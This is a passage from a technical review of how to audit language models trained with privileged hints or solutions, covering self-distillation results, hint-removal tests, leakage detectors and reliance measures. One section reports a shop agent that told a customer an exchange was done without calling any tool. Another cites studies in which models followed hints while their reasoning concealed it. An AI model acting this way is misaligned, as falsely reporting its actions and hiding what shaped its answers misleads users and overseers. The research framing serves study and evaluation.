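|---|---|---|---|---|
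| Hard problems | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| Hard problems | 4 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Hard problems | 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recovery | 1.7 billion | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Recovery | 4 billion | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| Recovery | 8 billion | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

The teacher can clearly use the right solution, and a shuffled one does not help. But its success often depended on copying. In a blind check of 105 improved answers to the hard problems, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 46% justified their own steps.

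A teacher can also finish a flawed attempt without locating the error, by abandoning the attempt and following the solution. To test for this, Qiu and Agarwal gave the teacher 200 pairs of excerpts per model. Each pair came from one attempt, with one excerpt ending before the first error and the other after it. The teacher flagged only 13% to 26% of the flawed excerpts when it had the solution and 15% to 23% when it didn't. It classified both excerpts in a pair correctly at most 14% of the time, and having the solution made no reliable difference.

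These figures may understate what the teacher can recognise, because the 3% to 21% of responses without a properly formatted verdict counted as wrong. OPSD uses the teacher's probabilities rather than its verdicts, so those probabilities need a separate test.

### Whether the targets favour better reasoning

Qiu and Agarwal scored the same attempts with and without the solution in the teacher's input. Adding the solution increased the divergence between teacher and student in every combination of model size and thinking mode, most of all on words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". The size of the increase did not predict how much the student learned. With a thinking teacher, the increase was almost twice as large on attempts written in thinking mode as on direct answers, yet training on direct answers produced the largest gains.

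If the targets reflected correctness, the teacher should disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones. On 894 pairs of right and wrong attempts, the AUROC of this disagreement after training was between 0.45 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the teacher the solution did not reliably change the AUROC. The measure averages over 512 tokens, so it could miss a useful signal at a few decisive tokens.

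A more local test began just before an error. The student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens each, and the auditors compared two ways of choosing one. The first took the continuation to which the student gave the highest probability, and the second took the one whose probability the informed teacher raised most relative to the student's. The student then completed each chosen continuation four times. Compared with the student's choice, the teacher's choice raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model (95% interval 1.5 to 10.1), but changed it by only +0.7 and −1.2 points for the two larger models. On a second dataset, no model showed a clear benefit.

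The automatic grader could have distorted this result. In a sample of answers it had marked wrong, the judging models accepted 16% of the smallest model's answers and 65% of the largest model's. Qiu and Agarwal therefore regraded every answer in the comparison. An auditor who measures differences of a few points should at least check a sample of the grades.

They also report that the targets contain useful alternatives that training fails to exploit, but chance alone could explain their evidence. They took 135 points where the 4-billion-parameter student and its teacher preferred different tokens, and completed the answer four times from each token. Choosing whichever token succeeded more often in these completions raised the success rate by 11.3 points. If both tokens led to success half the time, choosing this way would still appear to add about 14 points. Using separate completions to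 choose the token and to score it would remove this bias.

Poor targets may be a bigger problem in some subjects than in others. Qiu and Agarwal report that Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that token scores from an informed teacher barely separated right from wrong attempts on the AIME, and that training did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. On biology questions, how well the scores separated right from wrong attempts was consistent with how well the student learned.

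### Whether the student learns from the solution or from the thinking mode

Thinking mode can be on or off for the teacher, the student's training attempts and the final test. Qiu and Agarwal tried every combination, testing the students on five sets of competition problems. Standard OPSD brought no lasting gain when all three used the same mode. The two bigger models made their largest lasting gains when the teacher used thinking mode and the student answered directly in both training and the final test.

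They then repeated that combination with a teacher that saw only the problem. The table shows average scores over three 100-step training runs.

| Model size | Base model | Teacher with solution | Teacher with problem alone | Contribution of the solution (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8.7% | 8.5% | 9.9% | −1.4 (−2.9 to 0.3) |
| 4 billion | 16.1% | 28.7% | 43.9% | −15.2 (−22.8 to −10.9) |
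| 8 billion | 18.4% | 36.1% | 44.7% | −8.6 (−13.3 to −0.9) |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained almost 18 points from training with solutions, but would have gained 26 from training without them. How much the solutions contribute depends on when and how the auditor tests. After 20 steps, they had contributed 1.0 to 1.9 points at every model size. When students could think during the test, the solutions still contributed 2.6 points after 100 steps for the smallest model, and roughly nothing for the other two.

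Qiu and Agarwal call their explanation reasoning arbitrage, meaning that training makes the model's existing thinking-mode behaviour easier to bring out in direct answers. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 60% when it thinks and 16% when it answers directly. Qiu and Agarwal don't identify the mechanism. The student may simply learn to write long reasoning outside the thinking block, which an auditor could check by measuring answer lengths.

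The pattern is consistent with *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur et al., 2026), in which OPSD lowered the average score of each of the five thinking models tested by 0.8 to 6.4 points. In one comparison, a model scored 59.0% when trained with thinking off and 53.2% when trained with it on. Training with a larger teacher that received a worked solution also lowered scores on average, so the cause is not just that teacher and student are copies of the same model.

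Mixing the weights of trained models gave further evidence that the solutions did harm. Qiu and Agarwal combined two 4-billion-parameter models, one from problem-only training and one trained with solutions. With direct answers, the problem-only model scored 44%, an equal mixture 38%, and the model trained with solutions 29%. Moving the weights past the solution-trained model by half the distance between the two models lowered the score to 21%. The two kinds of training had changed the weights by almost the same amount but in different directions.

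### Whether repetition unlocks new problems

A student might need to see a solution more than once. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on small sets of questions, repeating each set about 16 times. The sets included questions that the base model had failed in all twelve attempts. When students answered directly, the share of these questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points.

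These were the training questions, and some of the earlier failures were probably bad luck or grading errors. Qiu and Agarwal ran a stricter test using only questions on which two judges confirmed that all 16 attempts had failed. This left 60, 24 and 11 questions for the three models. After training, only 3% to 7% of direct answers were correct, and no student reliably solved any of the questions. When the same students could think first, they were right 62% to 78% of the time. Repeated training had mostly made occasional successes more frequent. But the sets were so small that 16 passes amounted to only about 30, 12 and 6 weight updates, so longer training might do more.

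### Whether learning appears in unaided answers

To test expression separately, Qiu and Agarwal trained the two larger students on corrections they knew were good. A stronger model marked an error in a failed attempt and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher, which also saw the solution, continued from the error. Qiu and Agarwal kept only continuations that reached the right answer and explained their own steps. These corrections replaced a quarter, half or all of the ordinary OPSD updates.

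The students learned to predict corrections for new problems, and training on more corrections improved these predictions, but the students' own answers did not improve. The 4-billion-parameter student that was trained only on corrections succeeded 87.7% of the time when continuing from an error in a new problem, compared with 91.5% for the base model and 93.8% after standard OPSD. Its average competition score fell by 7.3 points from the base model's, and the 8-billion-parameter student's fell by 2.4 points.

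The content of the corrections seems to have caused much of this decline. In a control with the same errors and equally long texts, the smaller student scored 59.5% on the competitions after training on successful recoveries that the base model had written without the solution, compared with 53.2% after training on the teacher's corrections. The evidence on recovery is weaker, because the test had only 25 and 20 new questions and the base models already solved about nine in ten.

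### Purified OPSD

Some experiments suggest that information from solutions can reach the student. When teacher and student both think, a matched control without solutions has nothing to learn and should stay at the base model's score, so any gain with solutions comes from the solutions. In this setting, Qiu and Agarwal measured gains of 2.8 to 7.4 points on training questions. On new problems, however, all three models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below the base model after 100 steps of standard OPSD.

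Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, tried to prevent this decline by changing the targets. A frozen copy of the model reads the student's attempt three times, and computes the probability of each next token $v$ from a different input each time: $p_0(v)$ with the question alone, $p_T(v)$ with the question and the solution, and $p_R(v)$ with the solution alone. The new target is

$$P(v)=\frac1Z\;p_0(v)\left(\frac{p_T(v)}{p_R(v)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

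where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ controls the strength of the correction. The main experiments use $\beta=1$ and limit extreme ratios. Dividing by $p_R$ is meant to remove whatever the solution would suggest to a model that had not read the question.

Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to factoring an equation when it sees only the question, and 80% when it also sees the solution. If it also assigns 80% when it sees only the solution, the ratio of the probability with both to the probability with the solution alone is one for both options, so the target stays at 50%. If it assigns 60% from the solution alone, the target rises to about 73%. Computing the two additional probabilities increased training time by less than 10%.

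Across four thinking models and two training sets, Purified OPSD raised the average score on three competitions by 1.5 to 4.2 points over the base model, while standard OPSD changed it by −2.3 to +0.5 points. Shen and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for each method, which favours trained models over a base model with only one score. Qiu and Agarwal's replication used a fixed endpoint and found smaller gains of 1.9, 0.7 and 1.6 points at the three sizes of Qwen3. They also tested another thinking model, OLMo-3-7B, changing only the targets. It scored 58.5% with purified targets and 52.4% with ordinary ones, compared with 55.8% for the base model. On programming tasks, purification prevented a decline, but the student scored about the same as the base model.

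Qiu and Agarwal take the gains in mathematics as evidence that targets based on solutions can help, but the comparison lacks a control. If the solution were empty, $p_T$ would equal $p_0$, and the target would be proportional to $p_0^2/p_R$, with $p_R$ now computed without the question or a solution. This target still differs from $p_0$ because it exaggerates the influence of the question. Purified OPSD could therefore change the student, and perhaps improve it, without any solution. Running it with empty and shuffled solutions would show how much the matching solutions contribute.

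### A rule that can be counted

It is hard to trace what a student took from an ordinary solution, because the student might have produced the same reasoning anyway. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, avoid this problem with privileged texts that follow an unusual rule. They rewrote arithmetic and algebra problems, with their solutions, in base nine, where "10" means nine. The teacher reads the solution to each problem, while the student sees only the problem, with no indication of the base. For example, $(153-140)+(-3-(-2-(-8)))$ is 4 in ordinary arithmetic and 3 in base nine. A program then counts the correct base-nine answers to new problems.

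Zuin and colleagues removed problems that their solver could answer correctly in base ten, though some that the solver could not read may have remained. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 13% of the problems right. The best self-distillation on responses written by the teacher raised its accuracy by 51 percentage points, while training on the student's own responses, as in OPSD, raised it by up to 34. For a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, the gains were up to 40 points with the teacher's responses and up to 19 with the student's own.

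The experiment had no control in which the teacher was given only the problems, but such a teacher would have been unlikely to use base nine. Almost all of the gain must therefore have come from the privileged text. The averaging argument explains why this information transfers so well. The steps of a solution change from problem to problem, but every solution uses base nine, so the average teacher uses it too.

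Distillation still lost part of the information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions added 59 points for Qwen and 58 for Ministral, though it damaged other abilities more. The teacher's settings also mattered. In one comparison, letting the teacher's weights gradually follow the student's, instead of freezing them, added 42 points. An auditor could use a rule like base nine as a positive control. If a training method cannot transmit even that rule, its failure to transmit worked solutions is weak evidence about the solutions. The test counts only final answers, so it does not show whether the student's reasoning follows the rule throughout.

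### Matching results to stages

The four-stage audit covers small models and mostly mathematics, with at most three training runs per condition. Its stages use different problems and scores, so an auditor cannot subtract one stage's result from the next to measure how much information was lost. The results can still help an auditor choose which stage to investigate first.

| Pattern of results | Likely stage at fault |
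|---|---|
| The teacher solves no more problems with the right solution than with a shuffled one | Source |
| The teacher solves more problems, but its targets favour correct continuations no better than a problem-only teacher's | Encoding |
| With the loss unchanged, different targets from the same solutions turn a decline into a gain | Encoding |
| The targets favour correct continuations, but the student does not move towards them on new problems | Transmission |
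| The student improves on its training questions but not on new ones | Transmission |
| The student predicts good corrections to new problems but does not make them in its own answers | Expression |
| The student improves just as much with a problem-only teacher | None identified: the gain has another source, such as the teacher's thinking mode |
| A planted rule reaches the student's answers, but worked solutions contribute nothing | Probably encoding: the method can carry a shared rule, but not what is specific to each solution |

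## Testing the trained model with the hint removed or changed

Tracing information through the teacher and its targets requires access to the training run. An auditor who has only the finished model can still change its input and see how its answers change. This test matters most for models that had hints in their own prompts during training, because a model that has learned to solve problems and one that has learned to copy hints may get the same score when a hint is present.

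### Five versions of each question

The auditor gives the model every test question in five versions.

1. No hint: the question alone, in the form that users will send.
2. True hint: the kind of hint used in training, such as an outline of the correct solution.
3. False hint: an outline of the same form and length that leads to a particular wrong answer.
4. Irrelevant hint: a true hint for a different question.
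5. Claim only: the sentence that introduced hints in training, such as "An outline of the solution follows", with nothing after it.

The auditor keeps the sampling settings, length limit and number of attempts the same throughout. The auditor also tests the base model on the same five versions, because untrained models follow some hints too, and does the same with a matched control if there is one. The false answers should be plausible, such as the result of a dropped minus sign, because an absurd answer would test only whether the model notices absurdity.

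When the hint is false, accuracy alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from copying the hint or from confusion. The auditor therefore also measures the follow rate, which is how often the model gives the hint's wrong answer when given the hint, minus how often it gives that answer without a hint.

Suppose a developer trained a mathematics model with outlines in its prompt, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 new problems.

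| Result (invented figures) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no hint | 50% | 60% |
| Correct, true hint | 80% | 90% |
| Correct, false hint | 42% | 25% |
| Correct, irrelevant hint | 48% | 59% |
| Correct, claim only | 50% | 52% |
| Gives the false hint's answer when it sees that hint | 15% | 62% |
| Gives the same wrong answer without a hint | 2% | 2% |

The follow rate has risen from 13 points to 60 with training. This change does not show in the hint gap, which is 30 points before and after. The model has become better at mathematics and also much more likely to copy an answer from its prompt. Irrelevant outlines make almost no difference, so extra text is not the problem. The claim alone lowers the trained model's score by 8 points and leaves the base model's unchanged. The auditor should read the trained model's failures in that test, because it may be skipping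 steps that an outline would normally supply.

If true hints help and false ones do little harm, the model probably checks hints before using them, unless the false hints were easy to spot. If irrelevant hints help as much as true ones, the benefit comes from the format or style of the hint. If neither true nor false hints change the answers, the model is not using them. Penaloza and colleagues saw this during training, when a model's behaviour with and without the privileged information became almost identical. That model scored lower than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

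How to interpret a score also depends on the training method. An OPSD student never had a hint in its prompt during training, so a poor score with true hints may only mean that the prompt is unfamiliar. The same score would be much more surprising from a model trained on hinted prompts.

### Copied endings and invented results

A model's score with a hint can also be hard to interpret because models use hints in unexpected ways. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) put records of successful runs into the prompts of three untrained Qwen3 models. One test was ALFWorld, a household simulator in which an agent types commands such as "go to" and "take".

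When the record included the simulator's replies, between 52% and 97% of attempts began with the record's last action. In one task, the agent had to put a pepper shaker on a countertop. In all four attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model without thinking mode first tried to put down a shaker it had not picked up, and the simulator replied that nothing happened. The model still completed the task each time, so the copying did not show in its score. When the record was only a numbered list of actions, at most 1% of attempts began with the last action. The models instead followed the list in order, and 71% to 89% of their actions appeared in it word for word.

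In the other, more serious case, a customer in a simulated shop asked to exchange some earbuds for a cheaper pair. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model replied that the exchange was complete and that $26.48 had gone onto the customer's gift card, but it had not called any tool and the order was unchanged. The figures came from the record in its prompt, which included another agent's reasoning about the same request. With records like this, the model made no tool call in a third of its conversations, and 116 of the 130 conversations without a tool call quoted an order number or price from the record. When the records left out the reasoning, the share of conversations without a tool call fell to 0.7%.

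A student that works without hints cannot copy in this way, but the copying makes hinted scores a poor guide to what the student will learn. In ALFWorld, putting action lists in the thinking model's prompt raised its success rate by 30 points, while records with the simulator's replies raised it by 7.5. But after OPSD with the same material, the student trained with action lists scored 79% without hints, and the one trained with the records scored 92%.

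Zou and colleagues then separated copying from learning by changing the simulator so that completing a task revealed a key, and the score depended only on submitting that key. The untrained model scored 98.1% with just the key in its prompt, but training with OPSD and the same hint did not change the student's score. When the hint was a full record of the task, replacing the correct key with a false one changed the hinted score by 25 points but hardly affected what the student learned. Replacing the record with one from another task had little effect on the hinted score but nearly halved the trained student's score, to 45%.

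An auditor who tests agents should therefore score the actions in the log as well as the final answer. In the earbuds case, the auditor would check the shop's database.

### Training with hints and taking them away

Reinforcement learning on hinted prompts changes $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)$, the probability of an attempt $y$ given the prompt $x$ and hint $h$, but users will rely on $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reward term does not involve the model without the hint, so performance without the hint can improve only because both probabilities depend on the same weights.

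Penaloza and colleagues found such an improvement with one of their methods, which rewarded only attempts made with privileged information and penalised the model when its hinted behaviour moved away from its unhinted behaviour. Tested without hints on Travel Planner, a benchmark for planning trips with tools, the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 44.1%, compared with 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 23.6% before training.

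Several methods give hints only where the model fails without them. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduced NuRL, which adds a hint when every attempt at a problem has failed. The model writes the hint after seeing the correct answer. Training raised unaided scores on six benchmarks, and abstract hints worked best. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) gives hints only after learning has stalled, starting with general concepts and moving to concrete steps. On the 2024 AIME, training with this method led to a score 44.3% higher in relative terms than training with ordinary GRPO. The test has only thirty questions, so going from 9 correct answers to 13 would be an improvement of about that size. In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues put the opening of a known solution into the prompt for hard problems, and found that the model's ability to solve those problems carried over to prompts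 without the opening.

SAGE, the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, stops giving hints for a problem once the model can solve it alone. For each problem, it first samples attempts with no hint, then adds stronger hints until an attempt succeeds. When tested without hints, three models scored on average 1.2 to 2.0 points higher after SAGE than after GRPO. A variant that uses less compute, and can strengthen a problem's hint but never weaken it, usually did worse than full SAGE. This fits the idea that withdrawing hints helps, but full SAGE also sampled more attempts, which could explain some of the difference.

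*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. A stronger model divides each solution into steps and scores how much each step matters. The hardest problems start with the most steps in the prompt, and the easiest start with none. Each time the model being trained has practised a problem a set number of times, the method removes the least important remaining step. For example, a problem that starts with three steps and loses one every ten attempts has no hint left after 30.

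The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and six mathematics benchmarks, all without hints.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% |
| Most important steps, never withdrawn | 60.8% |
| Most important steps, gradually withdrawn | 62.6% |
| First quarter of the solution instead | 60.4% |
| First half of the solution instead | 56.5% |

Training with permanent hints still produced about three quarters of the total gain, so the model had clearly learned something it could use without them. Withdrawing the hints added 1.8 points, with gains of 0.9 to 2.4 points across all six benchmarks. The choice of hint mattered more, since giving half of the solution instead of a quarter lowered the score by 3.9 points.

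Fang and colleagues attribute the 1.8-point difference to over-reliance on permanent hints. Unaided scores alone cannot establish this, because the model whose hints disappeared also had more practice with prompts like those in the test. If permanent hints caused reliance, the model trained with them should also have a larger hint gap and follow more false hints. The comparison also needs several training runs, because Zhang and colleagues found a 1.8-point spread between runs that differed only in seed, although on a different benchmark.

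An auditor should ask the developer when it removed the last hints from training, and test saved checkpoints from before and after that point without hints. A model that had relied on hints should do badly at first and then recover. If its score without hints rises steadily, removing them probably made little difference.

### Counting leakage

The auditor should look for leakage in the no-hint and claim-only answers, because leakage involves information that the model was not given. The simplest detector searches for telltale words. Penaloza and colleagues flagged any conversation where the model used terms such as "hint", "secret", "privileged information" or "correct tool calls".

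During training, the share of flagged conversations rose for all three kinds of privileged information, but the model had that information in its prompt, so mentioning it was undesirable but not strictly leakage. When Penaloza and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student without hints on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the share stayed flat over 300 training steps.

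Yang and colleagues found the opposite in OPSD students, whose leaks increased throughout 100 steps. They also tried two narrower training targets. Leaks were most frequent when the student learned only the teacher's most probable token, and least frequent when the target covered only the student's most probable token. The first target may cause more leaks because it exaggerates stock phrases. If the teacher gives "reference" a 40% probability of being the next word, and every other word less, the target raises that to 100%.

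The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the conflict.

- The detector may have missed leaks. Penaloza and colleagues' word list does not include "reference solution", the phrase in Yang and colleagues' example.
- The students learned from different signals. Yang and colleagues' students only matched a teacher's probabilities, while Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded success at the task.
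- Penaloza and colleagues' final experiments deducted 0.1 from the reward for each telltale word. This reduced leakage in training only slightly, but it may have helped keep the test rate flat.
- The tasks invite different language. A model working through a mathematics problem has more occasion to mention a solution than one talking to a customer.

The word list is the easiest of these explanations to check, because an auditor can run the same broader detector on both sets of answers. If the difference remains, the auditor could test the second explanation by training the same model with and without the task reward.

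Detectors also produce false positives. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas from a set of earlier papers. The privileged information was a list of criteria drawn from a real paper that had followed from those earlier papers. The model wrote its own training examples with the criteria in its prompt, so the developers needed it to use the criteria without mentioning them. They compared seven ways of presenting the criteria and checked 50 outputs from each, using keywords, formatting checks and a full manual reading.

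With no precautions, all 50 outputs referred to the criteria. Two other methods each had two flagged outputs (4%), but all four were false positives in which the model used the word "criterion" in its ordinary academic sense.

If a detector flags a share $q$ of outputs, wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones and catches a share $s$ of real leaks, the true leakage rate is

$$t=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

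The share of the base model's answers that the detector flags is an estimate of $f$, the false positive rate, because the base model never trained with the privileged information and can't leak it. Suppose the detector flags 10% of the trained model's answers and 4% of the base model's, and catches 80% of the leaks in a sample labelled by people. The corrected leak rate is $(0.10 - 0.04)/(0.80 - 0.04) = 0.06/0.76$, or about 8%. The correction fails if training has made the model use words like "hint" more often in their ordinary sense, so someone should still read a sample of the flagged answers.

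A low keyword count can also mislead. One of the methods in *IdeaAnchor* rewrote the criteria as observations that were supposedly the model's own. None of its 50 outputs referred to the criteria, yet an automatic judge found that they satisfied every one. The model had used the privileged information fully without mentioning it. Keyword counts therefore measure only how often a model mentions a hint, and an auditor has to change the hint to find out whether the model used it. Finding no mentions in 50 independent outputs would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and these 50 may not be independent because they came from only ten problems.

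### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it used a hint, or reading its reasoning, is simpler than running these tests, but the model's account can be wrong in both directions. Yang and colleagues' student cited a reference solution that was not in its input, and the shop agent reported an exchange it had not made. More often, models use a hint and don't mention it in their explanation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for instance by making "(A)" the correct option in every example in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the biased answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

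Reasoning models mention the hints they use more often than other models do, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six such experiments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

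Simple hints like these are hard to detect with this kind of monitoring, because a model can follow them without any written reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, its reasoning almost always showed how it used the hint. A model's written reasoning is therefore more informative about a hint that takes several steps to apply than about one that simply gives the answer.

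Newer models have replaced all of those tested here, so an auditor should measure the mention rate for the model under audit, and can use its answers from the false-hint test to do so. In the invented example, the trained model gave the false hint's answer to 620 questions and would have given the same answer to about 20 of them anyway. If 150 of the other 600 answers mention the outline, the mention rate is 25%, and someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed three quarters of the copying.

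## Computing reliance from the model's probabilities

An auditor can remove or change a hint and see how the model's answers change. An auditor who can read the model's token probabilities can also compute how much more likely the hint makes a particular answer. This works even on problems the model almost never solves without the hint, where counting unaided successes would take thousands of attempts.

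### Hint reliance and its bound

Xia and colleagues define the hint reliance of an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ with a hint $h$ as

$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If $\rho(y)$ is zero, the hint does not change the answer's probability, and if it is 2.30, the hint makes the answer ten times as likely. The reliance for the whole problem, $\rho_c$, is the average of $\rho(y)$ over the correct answers that the model gives with the hint.

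This average has an exact relationship to the model's success rates. Let $p_h$ be the chance of a correct answer with the hint and $p$ the chance without it. The probability of any particular correct answer is the chance of being correct multiplied by that answer's share of all correct answers:

$$P_h(y)=p_h\,P_h(y\mid\text{correct}),\qquad P(y)=p\,P(y\mid\text{correct}).$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

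$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+\log\frac{P_h(y\mid\text{correct})}{P(y\mid\text{correct})}.$$

The first term is the same for every correct answer. Averaging the second over the correct hinted answers gives a KL divergence, so

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_h(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative. Therefore $\rho_c\ge\log(p_h/p)$, which rearranges to a lower bound on unaided success:

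$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}.$$

Suppose a model solves an equation 50% of the time with a hint and 5% of the time without one. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there are only two correct answers, one that factors the equation and one that expands it.

| Correct answer (invented figures) | Probability with hint | Probability without hint | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 0.45 | 0.024 | 2.93 |
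| Expanding | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.65 |
| Either | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.70 on average |

With the hint, 90% of correct answers factor the equation, compared with 48% without it. The KL term is $0.9\ln(0.90/0.48)+0.1\ln(0.10/0.52)$, or about 0.40. Adding $\ln(0.50/0.05)$, or 2.30, gives a reliance of 2.70. The bound is then $0.50\times e^{-2.70}$, or about 0.034, which is below the true rate of 0.05.

The bound equals the true rate times $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, here 0.67, so it is exact only when the hint leaves the mix of correct answers unchanged. Reliance alone therefore doesn't determine the model's success rate without the hint. If a hint left the success rate at 50% but changed the mix of correct answers by a KL term of 2.70, the reliance and the bound would be the same as in the example. An auditor who has measured both success rates can subtract $\log(p_h/p)$ from the reliance to find how much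 the hint changes the way the model solves the problem.

### From token probabilities to a score

1. Prepare two prompts for each problem that differ only in the hint.
2. Sample attempts with the hint at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Grade the attempts and record the success rate $p_h$.
3. Run the model over each correct attempt twice, once after each prompt. The model generates nothing here. It only assigns a log-probability to every token of the fixed text.
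4. Subtract the log-probabilities without the hint from those with it, and add up the differences over the attempt.
5. Average the totals for each problem and compute its bound. The identity holds for one problem and one hint at a time, so an auditor should not put averages over many problems into the formula.

Total reliance grows with the length of the answer. If a hint raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 on average, a 500-token answer has a reliance of 10. With $p_h$ at 50%, the bound is about 0.00002, which is correct but useless. Xia and colleagues therefore divide each answer's reliance by its length. This gives 0.02 per token, which an auditor can compare across answers of different lengths.

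Dividing reliance by the answer's length loses the guarantee, because the proof depends on the probability of the whole answer. Filler can also lower the score. A reliance of 10 is 0.1 per token in a 100-token answer, but only 0.02 if the answer also contains 400 tokens that the hint does not affect. Putting 0.02 into the formula would give a success rate of at least 49% without the hint, when the true rate could be one in ten thousand.

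The wording of the prompt also affects reliance. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing hints with "Here is a hint to help you:" raised reliance because the model then wrote phrases such as "Given the hint". If such a phrase has a probability of 10% with the hint and 0.01% without it, it adds 6.9 to the total and makes the bound a thousand times smaller, even if the mathematics that follows is identical.

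### Training with and without a penalty

Xia and colleagues used the score to train a model that writes hints for another model, the student. When all eight of the student's attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer reads one of the failures and the reference solution and proposes four hints. The student tries again with each. With $\hat\rho$ for reliance per token and $G=8$, the reward for a hint is

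$$\big[1-p_h^{G}-(1-p_h)^{G}\big]\cdot e^{-\max(\hat\rho,\,0)/0.3}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the student's new attempts include both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn. The second penalises reliance, and Xia and colleagues also trained without it for comparison. They tested every student without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

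| Student and test | Base model | GRPO | Hints, no penalty | Hints with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, broader tests | 22.5% | 33.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, broader tests | 46.7% | 47.4% | 49.2% | 51.0% |

The penalty raised all four averages by 0.8 to 1.8 points, but these gains are no larger than the spread that Zhang and colleagues found between seeds, and Xia and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each version. Reliance climbed steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it.

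The penalty also made the hints shorter, with fewer equations. For one geometry problem, the penalised writer suggested in 18 words that the student introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The other writer used 108 words and set up the equations. The student succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with the long one. Limiting hints to a few words and no equations might have worked as well as the penalty. A control with that rule would show whether the reliance score adds anything.

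### Which words the hint makes more likely

An answer's reliance is a sum over its tokens, so an auditor can find out which tokens it comes from. When a teacher reads privileged information $x^*$, the contribution of token $n$ is

$$u_n=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,x^*,y_{<n})}{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})}.$$

This has the form of pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It is positive when $x^*$ makes the token more likely and negative when $x^*$ makes it less likely. Under ideal conditions, its average over the teacher's possible outputs and values of $x^*$ is the mutual information that the student cannot remove from the distillation loss. The ratio that Shen and colleagues use in Purified OPSD has the same form.

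*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computed $u_n$ for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's attempts at the 2025 AIME. Access to the solution strongly raised the probability of words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds". It lowered the probability of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", in some places by a factor of about 500 million or more (20 or more on the log scale). Training the student to imitate this teacher therefore encourages the first group of words and discourages the second. As in the two-door case, the student may need to check things that the teacher, which has the solution, does not.

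They then trained students to move away from the informed teacher. Across five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.1 to 11.5 points higher than with GRPO. When students were trained toward the teacher, as is usual, it was 1.5 to 26.8 points lower than with GRPO. The reversed method also capped the signal and switched it off when the teacher became too certain, so the direction of training was not the only difference. The teacher's access to the solution may not have mattered, because moving away from any overconfident teacher might encourage useful hesitation. A run with shuffled solutions would test this.

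Calling $u_n$ mutual information is also slightly too strong. The term strictly requires the model's probability without $x^*$ to equal its average probability over all the values $x^*$ could take, and language model training doesn't ensure this. An auditor can safely read $u_n$ as the effect of one prompt on one token.

### What the information adds for a given class of models

Reliance and token scores describe one model in its current state. A model that has never learned to read pathologists' reports might not respond to them, although it could learn to use them with a little training. Usable information measures how much information a whole class of models could extract.

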